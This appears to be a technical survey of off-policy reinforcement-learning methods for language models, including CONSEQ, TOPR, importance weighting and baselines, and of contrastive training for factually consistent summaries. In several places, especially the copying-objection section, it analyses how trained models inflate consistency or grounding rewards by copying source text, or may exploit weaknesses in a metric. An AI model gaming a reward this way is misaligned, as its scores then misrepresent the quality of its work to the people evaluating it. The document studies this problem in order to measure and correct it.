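The true gradient gives an input with a success rate of 1% about a twenty-fifth of the weight of an input with a success rate of 50%. Log odds give both the same weight, and raising the success rate from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Dropping the factor therefore shifts effort towards very hard and very easy inputs. This is more a change of goal than an error, and it can be useful. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that common methods give less weight to both hard and easy prompts, and reports that an asymmetric weighting helped when training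 from scratch. With sampled positives, equal weights would make the update noisier because rare successes would need large weights, but using a reference output as the positive avoids this problem. CONSEQ's selection step also replaces the smooth weight with a crude one, counting documents in the matched sets fully and ignoring the rest.

CONSEQ's negative term, $\log(1-p)$, also has a different form. Its weight of $p/(1-p)$ concentrates it on mistakes that are still probable, which partly makes up for the frozen sets. In REINFORCE, the model rarely samples an improbable mistake, so it rarely lowers its probability further. A CONSEQ negative stays in the set however improbable it becomes, but its shrinking weight similarly reduces its influence on the update.

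Finally, CONSEQ turns graded scores into two classes. The true gradient weights each output by how far its reward lies above or below the average. CONSEQ treats an excellent reference and a fairly good one alike, and it never uses a mediocre summary. The update therefore does not reward replacing a bad summary with a mediocre one. It is also less sensitive to noise in the score, because an error in QUALS matters only if it moves a summary across a cut-off or changes which of the six samples ranks last.

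### The CONSEQ update on three outputs

Let C, the reference, be the positive and B the negative. Changing one part of the formula at a time shows what each change does to the logits:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| Without the factor $q(1-q)$ | 0.67 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| With C as the only positive | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| With $\log(1-p)$ for the negative (CONSEQ) | 0.27 | −1.40 | 1.13 |

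The last row is the sum of two gradients. The positive term contributes −0.20, −0.70 and 0.90. The negative term contributes 0.47, −0.70 and 0.23, which is the reversed gradient for B multiplied by $0.7/0.3$.

CONSEQ favours C over A by about four to one, although both earn a reward of 1 and the true gradient favours A by two to one. The skew comes entirely from the positive term. The negative term alone favours A by two to one, exactly as the true gradient does, because B is the only failure here, so $1 - p_B$ is the model's success rate.

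A small step along the CONSEQ update still raises the expected reward 86% as fast as a step of the same length along the true gradient. The update is also almost the same every time, because six samples include B in 99.9% of cases, whereas REINFORCE's estimate varied widely between draws.

The bias matters more later in training. CONSEQ changes A's logit by

$$p_A \left(\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} - 1\right)$$

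which turns negative once B's probability falls below one half. From then on, CONSEQ lowers the logit of a perfectly good output, and the loss reaches its minimum only when the model always writes C. The true gradient would stop as soon as the model always wrote A or C, in any proportion. In summarisation, this means that a model trained for long enough would give up its own correct summaries in order to imitate a journalist's. Stopping early limits the damage, which might be one reason why a single round worked best for Nan and colleagues.

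### Importance weights

The standard correction for frozen samples is to weight each one by how much more or less often the current model would produce it. If the samples come from a source $\mu$, such as an earlier version of the model, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ w(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

where the input $x$ is left out for brevity. If B's probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.07 since sampling, each old copy of B gets a weight of 0.1. The corrected estimate is unbiased as long as the source could produce every output the current model can.

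CONSEQ could in principle weight its negatives this way, but not its positives, because nobody knows the probability that a journalist would have written a given sentence.

The trouble with importance weights is their variance. A text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. Suppose that at every position the source chose between two tokens with equal probability, and the current model chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each token's ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8. The mean weight is exactly 1 at any length, but the variance is $1.04^T - 1$ for $T$ tokens:

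| Tokens | Median weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 |
| 1,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ |

At 1,000 tokens, almost every sample has a weight near zero, and the mean of 1 comes from rare samples with enormous weights. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with modern language models the accumulated weights often became too large for stable computation in the common 32-bit number format.

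Most training systems therefore weight each token only by its own ratio, $w_t$, and accept some bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, proved a limit on the resulting error. It grows with $e^D - 1$, where

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| \log w_t \right|$$

adds up how far the two models differ on each token. A drift of 0.1% per token over 1,000 tokens gives $D = 1$ and a factor of 1.7, while a drift of 1% gives $D = 10$ and a factor of about 22,000. The real error may be far below this limit, but the limit promises little once the model has moved noticeably.

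### Frozen negatives and the baseline

Training on old samples without any correction is riskier for negatives than for positives. Le Roux and colleagues consider rewards of 1 and −1. Applying the REINFORCE update to samples from a fixed source then maximises

$$\sum_{y:\, r(y)=1} \mu(y) \log p_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y:\, r(y)=-1} \mu(y) \log p_\theta(y)$$

The first sum has a maximum because no log probability can exceed zero, but the second, like gradient ascent, has no upper limit. In the example, B contributes $-0.7 \log p_B$, which is 7 when B's probability is $e^{-10}$ and 70 when it is $e^{-100}$. Making B less likely always improves the objective, so training keeps lowering B's probability. This doesn't happen with fresh samples, because the model would have stopped producing B.

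An inequality shows the same asymmetry from another side. Since $w \geq 1 + \log w$ for any positive $w$,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y)\, w(y)\, r(y) \;\geq\; \sum_y \mu(y) \left(1 + \log w(y)\right) r(y)$$

whenever all rewards are zero or positive. The right-hand side is, up to a constant, the objective of likelihood training weighted by reward. Raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward, even on old samples. For negative rewards the inequality reverses, so training raises an upper limit on the expected reward, which guarantees nothing.

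A baseline also works differently on old samples. Subtracting $b$ from every reward adds the term

$$-b\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = b\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the source. This term is zero only while the model still matches the source. After that, a positive baseline pushes the model away from the source and a negative one pulls it back. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the same effect as imitation: lowering the baseline adds a loss that trains the model to copy the responses of its older version.

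Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends if every output has its own logit. Let $\bar r_\mu$ be the source's average reward. For a baseline below $\bar r_\mu$, the final probabilities are

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \mu(y)\left(r(y) - b\right) - \tau\right)}{\bar r_\mu - b}$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that they sum to one. For the three outputs with rewards of 0 and 1, where $\bar r_\mu = 0.3$, the formula gives:

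| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the baseline rises, the model loses the failure first and then the rarer success, C. Losing C does no harm here, but with graded rewards the lost output may be the best one. Arnal and colleagues proved that a baseline below $\bar r_\mu$ never makes the model worse than its source, though training is slow when the baseline is very low. At or above $\bar r_\mu$ there is no such guarantee, and the model usually ends up producing a single output.

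*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same threshold by comparing the total weight of the positives with that of the negatives. A stable end point is possible when the positives have more weight. When the weights are equal, the model drifts, and when the negatives have more weight, no stable end point exists. With a baseline $b$, the positives have more weight exactly when $b$ is below the source's average reward.

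The objective is unbounded whenever any frozen negative remains, but the probabilities can still settle. They do in the row with a baseline of 0.2, where the objective goes to infinity as B vanishes, because B has its own logit, which can fall forever without disturbing A or C. In a neural network, the outputs share parameters, so the endless push on B can also affect other outputs. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a baseline guarantees stability only if it is as low as the lowest reward, and at that point the model no longer learns anything from the negatives.

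### The asymmetric correction in TOPR

TOPR keeps the negatives but lets their influence fade. Its update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ c(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \right], \qquad c(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y) \geq 0 \\ \min\left(w(y), 1\right) & \text{if } r(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

Each negative output gets its importance weight, capped at 1. The weight goes to zero as the model stops producing that output, so the objective can gain only a finite amount from eliminating it. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the whole objective is then bounded, and that it would be unbounded if the weight on negatives had any minimum above zero. The cap prevents a single negative with a huge weight from badly damaging the model.

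TOPR gives every positive output a weight of 1, as likelihood training does, and applies the importance correction only to negatives. A positive's importance weight would be tiny if the model had become unlikely to generate it, which is when training on it matters most.

At the start of training, all the weights are 1 and TOPR's expected update equals the true gradient. TOPR's update becomes biased only as the model moves away from the source, whereas CONSEQ's is biased from the first step. Both methods have bounded objectives, since $\log(1-p)$ can't exceed zero. But TOPR reduces the weight on a negative much faster than token-by-token unlikelihood training does. If the probability of a 20-token negative falls from $e^{-20}$ to $e^{-30}$, its TOPR weight falls from 1 to 0.00005, while the unlikelihood weight on each token only falls from 0.58 to 0.29.

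### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and high-school competition problems from MATH. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH. The reward was 1 if a solution's final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. They then trained with each method for one pass over these fixed solutions, with no KL penalty and no baseline.

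On GSM8K, uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the prompt's worked examples had taught the model to use. PPO's outputs stayed readable, but it made little progress because it stops learning from a sample once the sample's probability ratio moves too far from 1, and this soon happened to most samples. TOPR performed best, followed by DPO.

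Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but clearly weaker than TOPR. The incorrect solutions helped most on problems the model had rarely or never solved. TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy on MATH.

The experiments give less support to the exact form of the correction. With the default settings, ordinary uncapped importance weights worked as well as TOPR, but only because the software limited the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and used data with 60% negatives, these weights made the model worse. 31% of its solutions were bad, compared with 12% for the original model. TOPR still improved on the original. A version that capped the weights of both positives and negatives reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR but did worse when positives were scarce. Treating positives differently seems to make training more robust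 without raising peak accuracy.

### The best share of positives

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between positives and negatives. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline $b$ gives each positive a weight of $1-b$ and each negative a weight of $1+b$. If a fraction $s$ of the data is positive, the effective share of positives is

$$\tilde s = \frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b) + (1-s)(1+b)}$$

A baseline of 0.7 lowers the effective share of positive examples from 50% to 15%, while a baseline of −0.23 raises it from 10% to 15%.

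One experiment used two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% positives and one with 50%, and used the baseline to vary the effective share of positives from 1% to 100%. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest at an effective share of 10–20% for both datasets and fell markedly above 50%. The best range on MATH was also about 10–20%. Choosing data with the right share of positives worked slightly better than adjusting the share with a baseline.

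Arnal and colleagues recommend emphasising positives. They require a baseline below the average reward, which puts the effective share of positives above 50%. Their algorithm doesn't correct the negatives, whereas in TOPR each negative counts for less as the model unlearns it. TOPR can therefore start with far more negatives, because the balance shifts towards positives during training.

Part of the benefit may come from giving hard problems more weight rather than from the negatives themselves. Easy problems have many correct solutions, so a dataset with mostly positives consists largely of problems the model can already solve. Lowering the share of positives shifts the weight toward harder ones.

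Le Roux and colleagues used this idea in a sampling rule for repeated rounds of training. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions. The rule keeps only the first correct one and fills the rest of the training batch with randomly chosen incorrect ones. On GSM8K, the rule gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% with randomly drawn solutions. On MATH, it helped less in the early rounds, when correct solutions were so rare that each one was valuable.

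CONSEQ also keeps one positive per input but pairs it with a single negative, so 50% of its examples are positive. That is too many by TOPR's standard, but the comparison is loose because CONSEQ uses a different negative term and its positives are references the model might never have written.

TOPR also raised an 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy at judging MATH solutions from 32.6% to 70.9%. Much of this gain came from better formatting, as the share of verdicts that a program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

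### Later work on old samples

Developers still reuse samples because generating them takes a lot of computation and large systems often generate and train at the same time. Recent experiments suggest that the importance weight matters less than limiting how far the model moves. In GRPO, the token ratio weights the gradient and also triggers clipping, which ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these two roles separately in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with two updates per batch of samples. Removing the weights hardly affected stability, but training became unstable without clipping.

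Their result applies to samples that are at most a few updates old, so it is weak evidence about a method like CONSEQ, which uses the same samples throughout. They also found that GRPO collapsed within 800 steps when every update used fresh samples, because the ratio is then always 1 and clipping never takes effect. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, found training on fresh samples stable. The models and tasks differed, but the collapse shows old samples are not the only cause of instability.

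Zhang and colleagues replaced clipping with a rule that skips any output whose tokens have an average probability above roughly 0.86 under the current model. The rule kept training stable on fresh samples and matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics. It also cut training time by about 18% because the system no longer had to compute probabilities under the older model.

Li and colleagues use a random test to decide which tokens need a weight. A token passes with probability $w_t / M_t$, where $M_t$ is the largest ratio of any token at that position. Tokens that pass follow the current model's distribution exactly and get weight 1, while the others keep $w_t$. Li and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics and search tasks with about 1% more computing time. However, the combined estimate is biased. In the two-token example above, the token whose probability rose to 0.6 always passes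 and gets weight 1, but its correct weight is 1.2. The method therefore reduces the variance of the correction but also weakens it. That it still improves results fits the finding that the weights are often dispensable.

Other methods control the balance between positives and negatives. Xi and colleagues adjust the clipping limits at each update until the positives contribute at least a target share of the loss. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and 80.0 on the 2025 one. Huo and colleagues keep the weight of fairly probable negatives unchanged and shrink it exponentially for those below a probability threshold, much as TOPR does. The simplest option is to lower the baseline. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model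 from 46.4 to 48.5, but the improvement was not consistent across benchmarks.

Systems that generate text and train at the same time need further safeguards. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including M2PO, which limits the average squared weight, and VCPO, which lowers the learning rate when a few samples dominate the batch. *COPC* (2026) adds that old samples also distort a critic-based estimate of how good each token was, because the rest of the text came from the older model, and correcting the weights alone does not remove this error.

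A different approach changes the objective so that old samples no longer need a correction. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked when the best model is a resting point for a broad class of policy-gradient updates on old samples. They proved that this requires either importance weights for whole texts or a KL penalty with the right baseline. The second option works because the best model under a KL penalty, the same $p^*$ that CoPG aims for, has an equal penalised reward for every output:

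$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z$$

Here $Z$ depends only on the input, so subtracting the average leaves zero for every output. The update therefore stops at the best model, regardless of where the samples came from. CoPG relies on the same fact. CONSEQ has neither ingredient, and in the three-output example it would push a model that always writes A towards writing C.

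Cohen and colleagues based a training method for code on this identity. It fits the model's probabilities to the penalised optimum and can learn from any program, including those from earlier runs or human experts. Models trained this way solved more programming-contest problems within ten attempts than models trained with PPO, and they learned faster when old programs were reused.

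## Results in summarisation

In the 2021 experiments, CONSEQ made news summaries somewhat more consistent with their articles, with little or no drop in ROUGE. Papers on later methods that also train on high- and low-scoring summaries report larger gains. But a model can raise most consistency scores by copying more of the article, and few of these studies measured copying.

### CONSEQ's scores

Nan and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large separately on XSum and CNN/DailyMail by likelihood training, then trained each model further with CONSEQ. They measured consistency with QAGS and FactCC, neither of which they had used to sort the training summaries. QAGS is the slow question-answering check that QUALS approximates, and FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether an article supports a claim. The table also includes five variants of the method. All scores are out of 100.

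| Training | XSum: QAGS | XSum: FactCC | XSum: ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM: QAGS | CNN/DM: FactCC | CNN/DM: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 29.77 | 23.64 | 45.18 | 82.84 | 68.33 | 44.24 |
| CONSEQ | 34.36 | 22.42 | 44.67 | 84.75 | 72.83 | 44.40 |
| Positive set only | 31.92 | 22.68 | 45.02 | 83.84 | 69.40 | 44.62 |
| Online | 32.26 | 23.68 | 45.22 | 83.08 | 68.16 | 44.70 |
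| Weighted by reward | 31.39 | 21.68 | 44.42 | 83.54 | 70.03 | 44.04 |
| Sorted by matching answers | 32.76 | 22.75 | 44.54 | 84.97 | 70.54 | 44.23 |
| Sorted by ROUGE | 28.47 | 23.76 | 44.59 | 79.28 | 63.50 | 41.17 |

CONSEQ raised QAGS by 4.6 points on XSum and 1.9 on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 fell by half a point on XSum and rose slightly on CNN/DailyMail. Some corrections were large. One article reported that 705 emails and passwords from government agencies had leaked. The likelihood-trained model changed the figure to "more than 700,000", while CONSEQ's summary gave "more than 705", which is nearly right.

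QAGS scores are not fully independent evidence for this method, because QAGS and QUALS both use questions about the summary, and their models were trained on the same two question-answering datasets. The metrics may therefore share weaknesses that a summariser could learn to exploit. Nan and colleagues also report only one score per model, with no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

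### What the variants show

Training on the positive set alone produced about half of the QAGS gain on each dataset (2.15 of 4.59 points on XSum and 1.00 of 1.91 on CNN/DailyMail), and the negatives account for the rest. Nan and colleagues did not try the obvious control of further likelihood training on the same number of randomly chosen references, so it is hard to separate the benefit of choosing good references from the benefit of more training at a low learning rate.

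The online variant kept the highest ROUGE-1 on both datasets, but on CNN/DailyMail it raised QAGS by only 0.24. Fresh samples may still have helped, while the weaker selection from small batches hurt.

Weighting each summary by its reward gave worse results than treating all summaries in a set equally. Another variant has the question model answer from the article and counts the words its answer shares with the original answer, whereas QUALS uses the probability of the original answer given the article. This variant did slightly better than QUALS on CNN/DailyMail and worse on XSum. Nan and colleagues suggest that using probabilities lowers the score less when two answers express the same meaning in different words.

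Sorting by ROUGE lowered QAGS on both datasets, so CONSEQ needs a metric that measures consistency. More surprisingly, it also lowered ROUGE, by three points on CNN/DailyMail. Nan and colleagues point out that likelihood training has already raised ROUGE, and that the articles that still score badly may be those whose references contain invented details. The design of the sets probably made this worse, because every reference gets a perfect ROUGE score against itself, so ROUGE cannot separate good references from bad ones. The selection then depends only on the samples, and it favours articles whose references the model predicts least well.

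### FactCC's disagreement on XSum

FactCC rose by 4.5 points on CNN/DailyMail, in line with QAGS, but fell by 1.2 points on XSum. The XSum test set has about 11,300 articles, so a drop of this size is probably not due to chance in which articles were chosen.

Nan and colleagues blame the metric, FactCC, which they found accepts only 21.0% of the XSum references. Its developers had assumed that summaries mostly paraphrase single sentences or short spans of the source, which XSum's do not. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, likewise found that FactCC worked poorly on their datasets until they trained it on human judgements of similar summaries.

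A low score for the references does not by itself show that a metric is broken. Maynez and colleagues found that only about 23% of XSum references are free of unsupported words. FactCC accepts a similar share, 21.0%, though it may still reject the wrong summaries.

The drop in FactCC score could also come from imitating the references. CONSEQ's positives are all references, so the model may have learned to write more like the journalists, which would move its score from 23.6 towards their 21.0. Training only on the positives also lowered the score, to 22.7. But this explanation is incomplete too, because those references were selected for consistency using QUALS.

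### The human comparison

Nan and colleagues also asked people to compare CONSEQ's summaries with those from likelihood training on 100 test articles from each dataset. The ten annotators were native English speakers with training in linguistic annotation. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table gives the number of articles for which CONSEQ's summary was judged better, worse or equal.

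| Quality | XSum: better | XSum: worse | XSum: equal | CNN/DM: better | CNN/DM: worse | CNN/DM: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 18 | 9 | 73 | 18 | 7 | 75 |
| Informativeness | 22 | 9 | 69 | 42 | 22 | 36 |
| Grammar | 4 | 2 | 94 | 5 | 6 | 89 |

Nan and colleagues include no significance test, so the p-values here were calculated for this report with a sign test. The test leaves out ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For consistency, the two-sided p-value is about 0.12 on XSum (18 against 9) and about 0.04 on CNN/DailyMail (18 against 7). Combining the two datasets gives 36 against 16 and a p-value of about 0.008. These results suggest that the improvement is real, but the XSum result would not be convincing alone.

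The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.136 for consistency on XSum and 0.237 on CNN/DailyMail. Most disagreements were between an annotator who saw a difference and one who chose "equal". When Nan and colleagues counted "equal" as agreeing with either preference, kappa rose to 0.837 and 0.945. This measure is lenient, but it shows that annotators seldom preferred opposite summaries.

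Informativeness improved more clearly than consistency, with sign-test p-values of about 0.03 on XSum and 0.02 on CNN/DailyMail. CONSEQ's gain in consistency therefore doesn't seem to come from leaving out details that are easy to get wrong.

### BRIO and ROUGE

A year later, *BRIO* (2022) ranked candidates by ROUGE and improved ROUGE scores as a result, which CONSEQ had failed to do. BRIO's ranked candidates all come from a model, so the reference is never one of them.

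| Dataset | Starting model | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| XSum | PEGASUS | 47.46 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | BART | 55.78 | 57.75 |

Most of BRIO's improvement came from the contrastive term in its loss. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 was 46.01 when this term had the same weight as the likelihood term, 47.78 when it had 100 times that weight, and 46.83 at 1,000 times. A second round of sampling and training raised the score from 47.78 to 48.01, whereas CONSEQ worked best with one round.

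For an ordinary BART model, searching more widely for a probable summary makes the result worse. ROUGE-1 fell from 44.29 to 42.79 when the search kept 100 partial summaries at a time instead of 4. With BRIO, the same change raised ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.23. This is direct evidence that BRIO's loss taught the model to give better summaries higher probabilities, at least as measured by ROUGE.

Training for higher ROUGE did not reliably make summaries more factually consistent. In *BRIDO*, Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) checked BRIO's summaries with QAFactEval, a question-answering metric. On CNN/DailyMail, its score for the overlap between answers was 80.6 for BART, 65.9 for BRIO and 48.6 for the reference summaries. On XSum, it was 20.3 for PEGASUS, 19.0 for BRIO and 15.1 for the references. By this measure, BRIO moved the models towards references that were less consistent than the models' own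 summaries. However, GPT-4 rated BRIO's summaries as slightly more consistent than those of the starting models, so it is uncertain how much consistency BRIO lost.

Lee and colleagues kept BRIO's loss but ranked each candidate mainly by its average ROUGE overlap with the other candidates. They reasoned that true details would appear in many candidates, while invented ones would vary. On CNN/DailyMail, this raised the QAFactEval score from BRIO's 65.9 to 75.5, still below BART's. On XSum, the score was 20.4, about the same as PEGASUS's. The models kept only part of BRIO's gain in ROUGE.

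### Ranking by consistency metrics

Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, replaced ROUGE with metrics meant to detect factual errors. They trained with BRIO's loss on only 1,000 articles per dataset. One version ranked the candidate summaries by BARTScore, here the probability of the summary given the article. Another used DAE, a classifier that checks each grammatical link between words in the summary and scores the summary by its least reliable link. The control ranked candidates by ROUGE.

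An expert annotator read 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 200 XSum summaries from each model. A summary counted as consistent only if everything in it was also in the article. The annotator rated relevance from 1 to 5.

| Ranking metric | CNN/DM: consistent | CNN/DM: relevance | CNN/DM: ROUGE-1 | XSum: consistent | XSum: relevance | XSum: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 45.75 | 38% | 3.25 | 47.28 |
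| BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 41.07 | 51% | 3.50 | 41.85 |
| DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 42.20 | 50% | 3.29 | 44.38 |

These differences are much larger than those in the CONSEQ comparison, and the metric must have caused them, since nothing else changed. But the control was also trained to raise ROUGE, which probably made it less consistent than an ordinary summariser, judging by the results of Lee and colleagues. The human evaluation did not include a model trained on likelihood alone, so the gain over such a model on CNN/DailyMail could be considerably smaller than 23 points.

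The 99% on CNN/DailyMail may reflect copying. Copying raises BARTScore because a sentence taken straight from the article is easy to predict from it. ROUGE fell by almost five points, and Chern and colleagues did not measure how much their models copied.

### Dialogue summaries written by a larger model

Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, used a large language model, GPT-3.5, to write both the good and the bad examples. The model wrote three summaries of each dialogue and then inserted errors into each one. The researchers used these summaries to train three smaller models on SAMSum, a set of messenger-style chats, and DialogSum, a set of everyday conversations.

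The experiments compared ordinary training on the human references with likelihood training on both the references and the GPT-3.5 summaries. Further experiments added one of two contrastive losses. The first trains the model to make the least probable good summary more probable than the most probable bad one by a margin. The second pushes apart the model's internal representations of good and bad summaries, as CLIFF does. The table shows consistency measured by AlignScore, on a scale from 0 to 1.

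| Model and dataset | References only | GPT-3.5 summaries added | With margin loss | With representation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SAMSum | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PEGASUS, SAMSum | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5, SAMSum | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| BART, DialogSum | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PEGASUS, DialogSum | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5, DialogSum | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

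Most of the improvement came from better positives. The negatives added at most 0.04. The margin loss, which is closer to CONSEQ because it acts on the summaries' probabilities, made PEGASUS slightly worse on both datasets. When GPT-4o or a similar model rates consistency instead, the margin loss does worse than the GPT-3.5 summaries alone in four of the six rows. In CONSEQ, the negatives accounted for about half the gain, perhaps because its positives were ordinary news references that left more errors to correct.

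Flan-T5 with the representation loss reached almost the same scores without the human references. With only 300 dialogues, its AlignScore was 0.89, compared with 0.91 with 13,000. The new summaries were longer than the references, which helps explain why ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.5 to between 0.3 and 0.4 for most models. Zhu and colleagues had no human evaluation of these results, and they used AlignScore to choose which version of each model to keep, so the AlignScore figures may overstate how well all of their methods work.

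### The copying objection

The main objection to reported gains in consistency is that a model can achieve them by copying. A summary made of sentences from the article is almost always consistent with it, but it may be a poor summary, and a model that learns to copy has not learned to get facts right in its own words.

Ladhak and colleagues devised a way to test whether a summariser is more consistent with the article only because it copies more. They measured coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that occur in the article, and split the training data into four parts by the coverage of the reference summaries. They trained a BART model on each part, with nothing else designed to improve consistency. These four models serve as controls for how much consistency comes from copying alone. A better method should be more consistent than a control with the same coverage.

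The results below are for Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. Three annotators judged each of 200 headlines per model. The last column is a linear interpolation between the nearest control models.

| Model | Coverage | Judged consistent | Control with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | |
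| Control, third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | |
| All training data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation ignores the training examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and DAE-based training ignores the words that the DAE classifier labels as unsupported. Both seem to improve on ordinary training by three or four points, but they also lead to more copying, and neither beats the control. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, only DAE-based training beats the control.

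The selector takes one headline from each of the four control models and, from those that a retrained FactCC accepts, picks the one with the most new wording. Its headlines contained less copied text than those from ordinary training and were slightly more consistent. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the headlines instead, consistency rose to 98.0 with a coverage of only 63.6. The candidates therefore included good summaries in new words, which a method like CONSEQ could in principle put in its positive set.

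Nobody appears to have run this test on CONSEQ, and Nan and colleagues report no measure of copying. Their examples suggest that it copied from the articles in CNN/DailyMail. In one, the likelihood-trained model wrote that police had found footage of a man following three other women, while CONSEQ repeated a 22-word sentence from the article, changing only the opening "Now". Its summaries of a new metro line and of three plane spotters in Dubai also copy long stretches word for word. The paper presents these examples to show corrected errors, so they may not be typical.

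On XSum, however, CONSEQ's gain of 4.6 QAGS points does not seem to come from copying, because its FactCC score fell. Ladhak and colleagues found that FactCC scores on Gigaword rose with coverage, so copying should have raised CONSEQ's score.

BRIO shows that contrastive training does not necessarily increase copying. In its CNN/DailyMail summaries, 23.8% of word pairs did not appear in the article, compared with 9.2% for BART and 48.7% for the references. ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the references, which contain a lot of new wording. How much a model copies seems to depend more on the metric than on the loss.

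Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this effect in long answers based on retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the passages support. If $s_c$ is the support rate of copied sentences, $s_a$ that of sentences the model writes itself, and $\rho$ the share of copied sentences, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one set of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones were unsupported. At those rates, a model that increases its share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises its reward from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more accurate.

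In experiments with Qwen3.5-9B, training with GRPO raised the share of copied words on one question set from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs as CONSEQ does, raised the copied share to 53.4%. Using only pairs in which both answers had similar shares of copied words reduced this to 44.9%, still above the original 38.8%. Penalising copying directly worked badly because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

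Pham and colleagues solved much of the problem by changing what counts as good. Their reward credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds information that is not in the question. Across four models and five question sets, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. However, two language models that compared whole answers rated those from after training only about as good as those from before.

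Summaries are shorter than these answers, and copying may explain less of the gain in summarisation. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, pairing positives that copy more with negatives that copy less improved consistency no more than the average selection rule did. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes a change to how a model searches for its summary, without new training. On 200 XSum articles, human-rated consistency rose by 29.9% in relative terms, while a measure of new wording fell by 7.3%.

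### Summarisation since 2025

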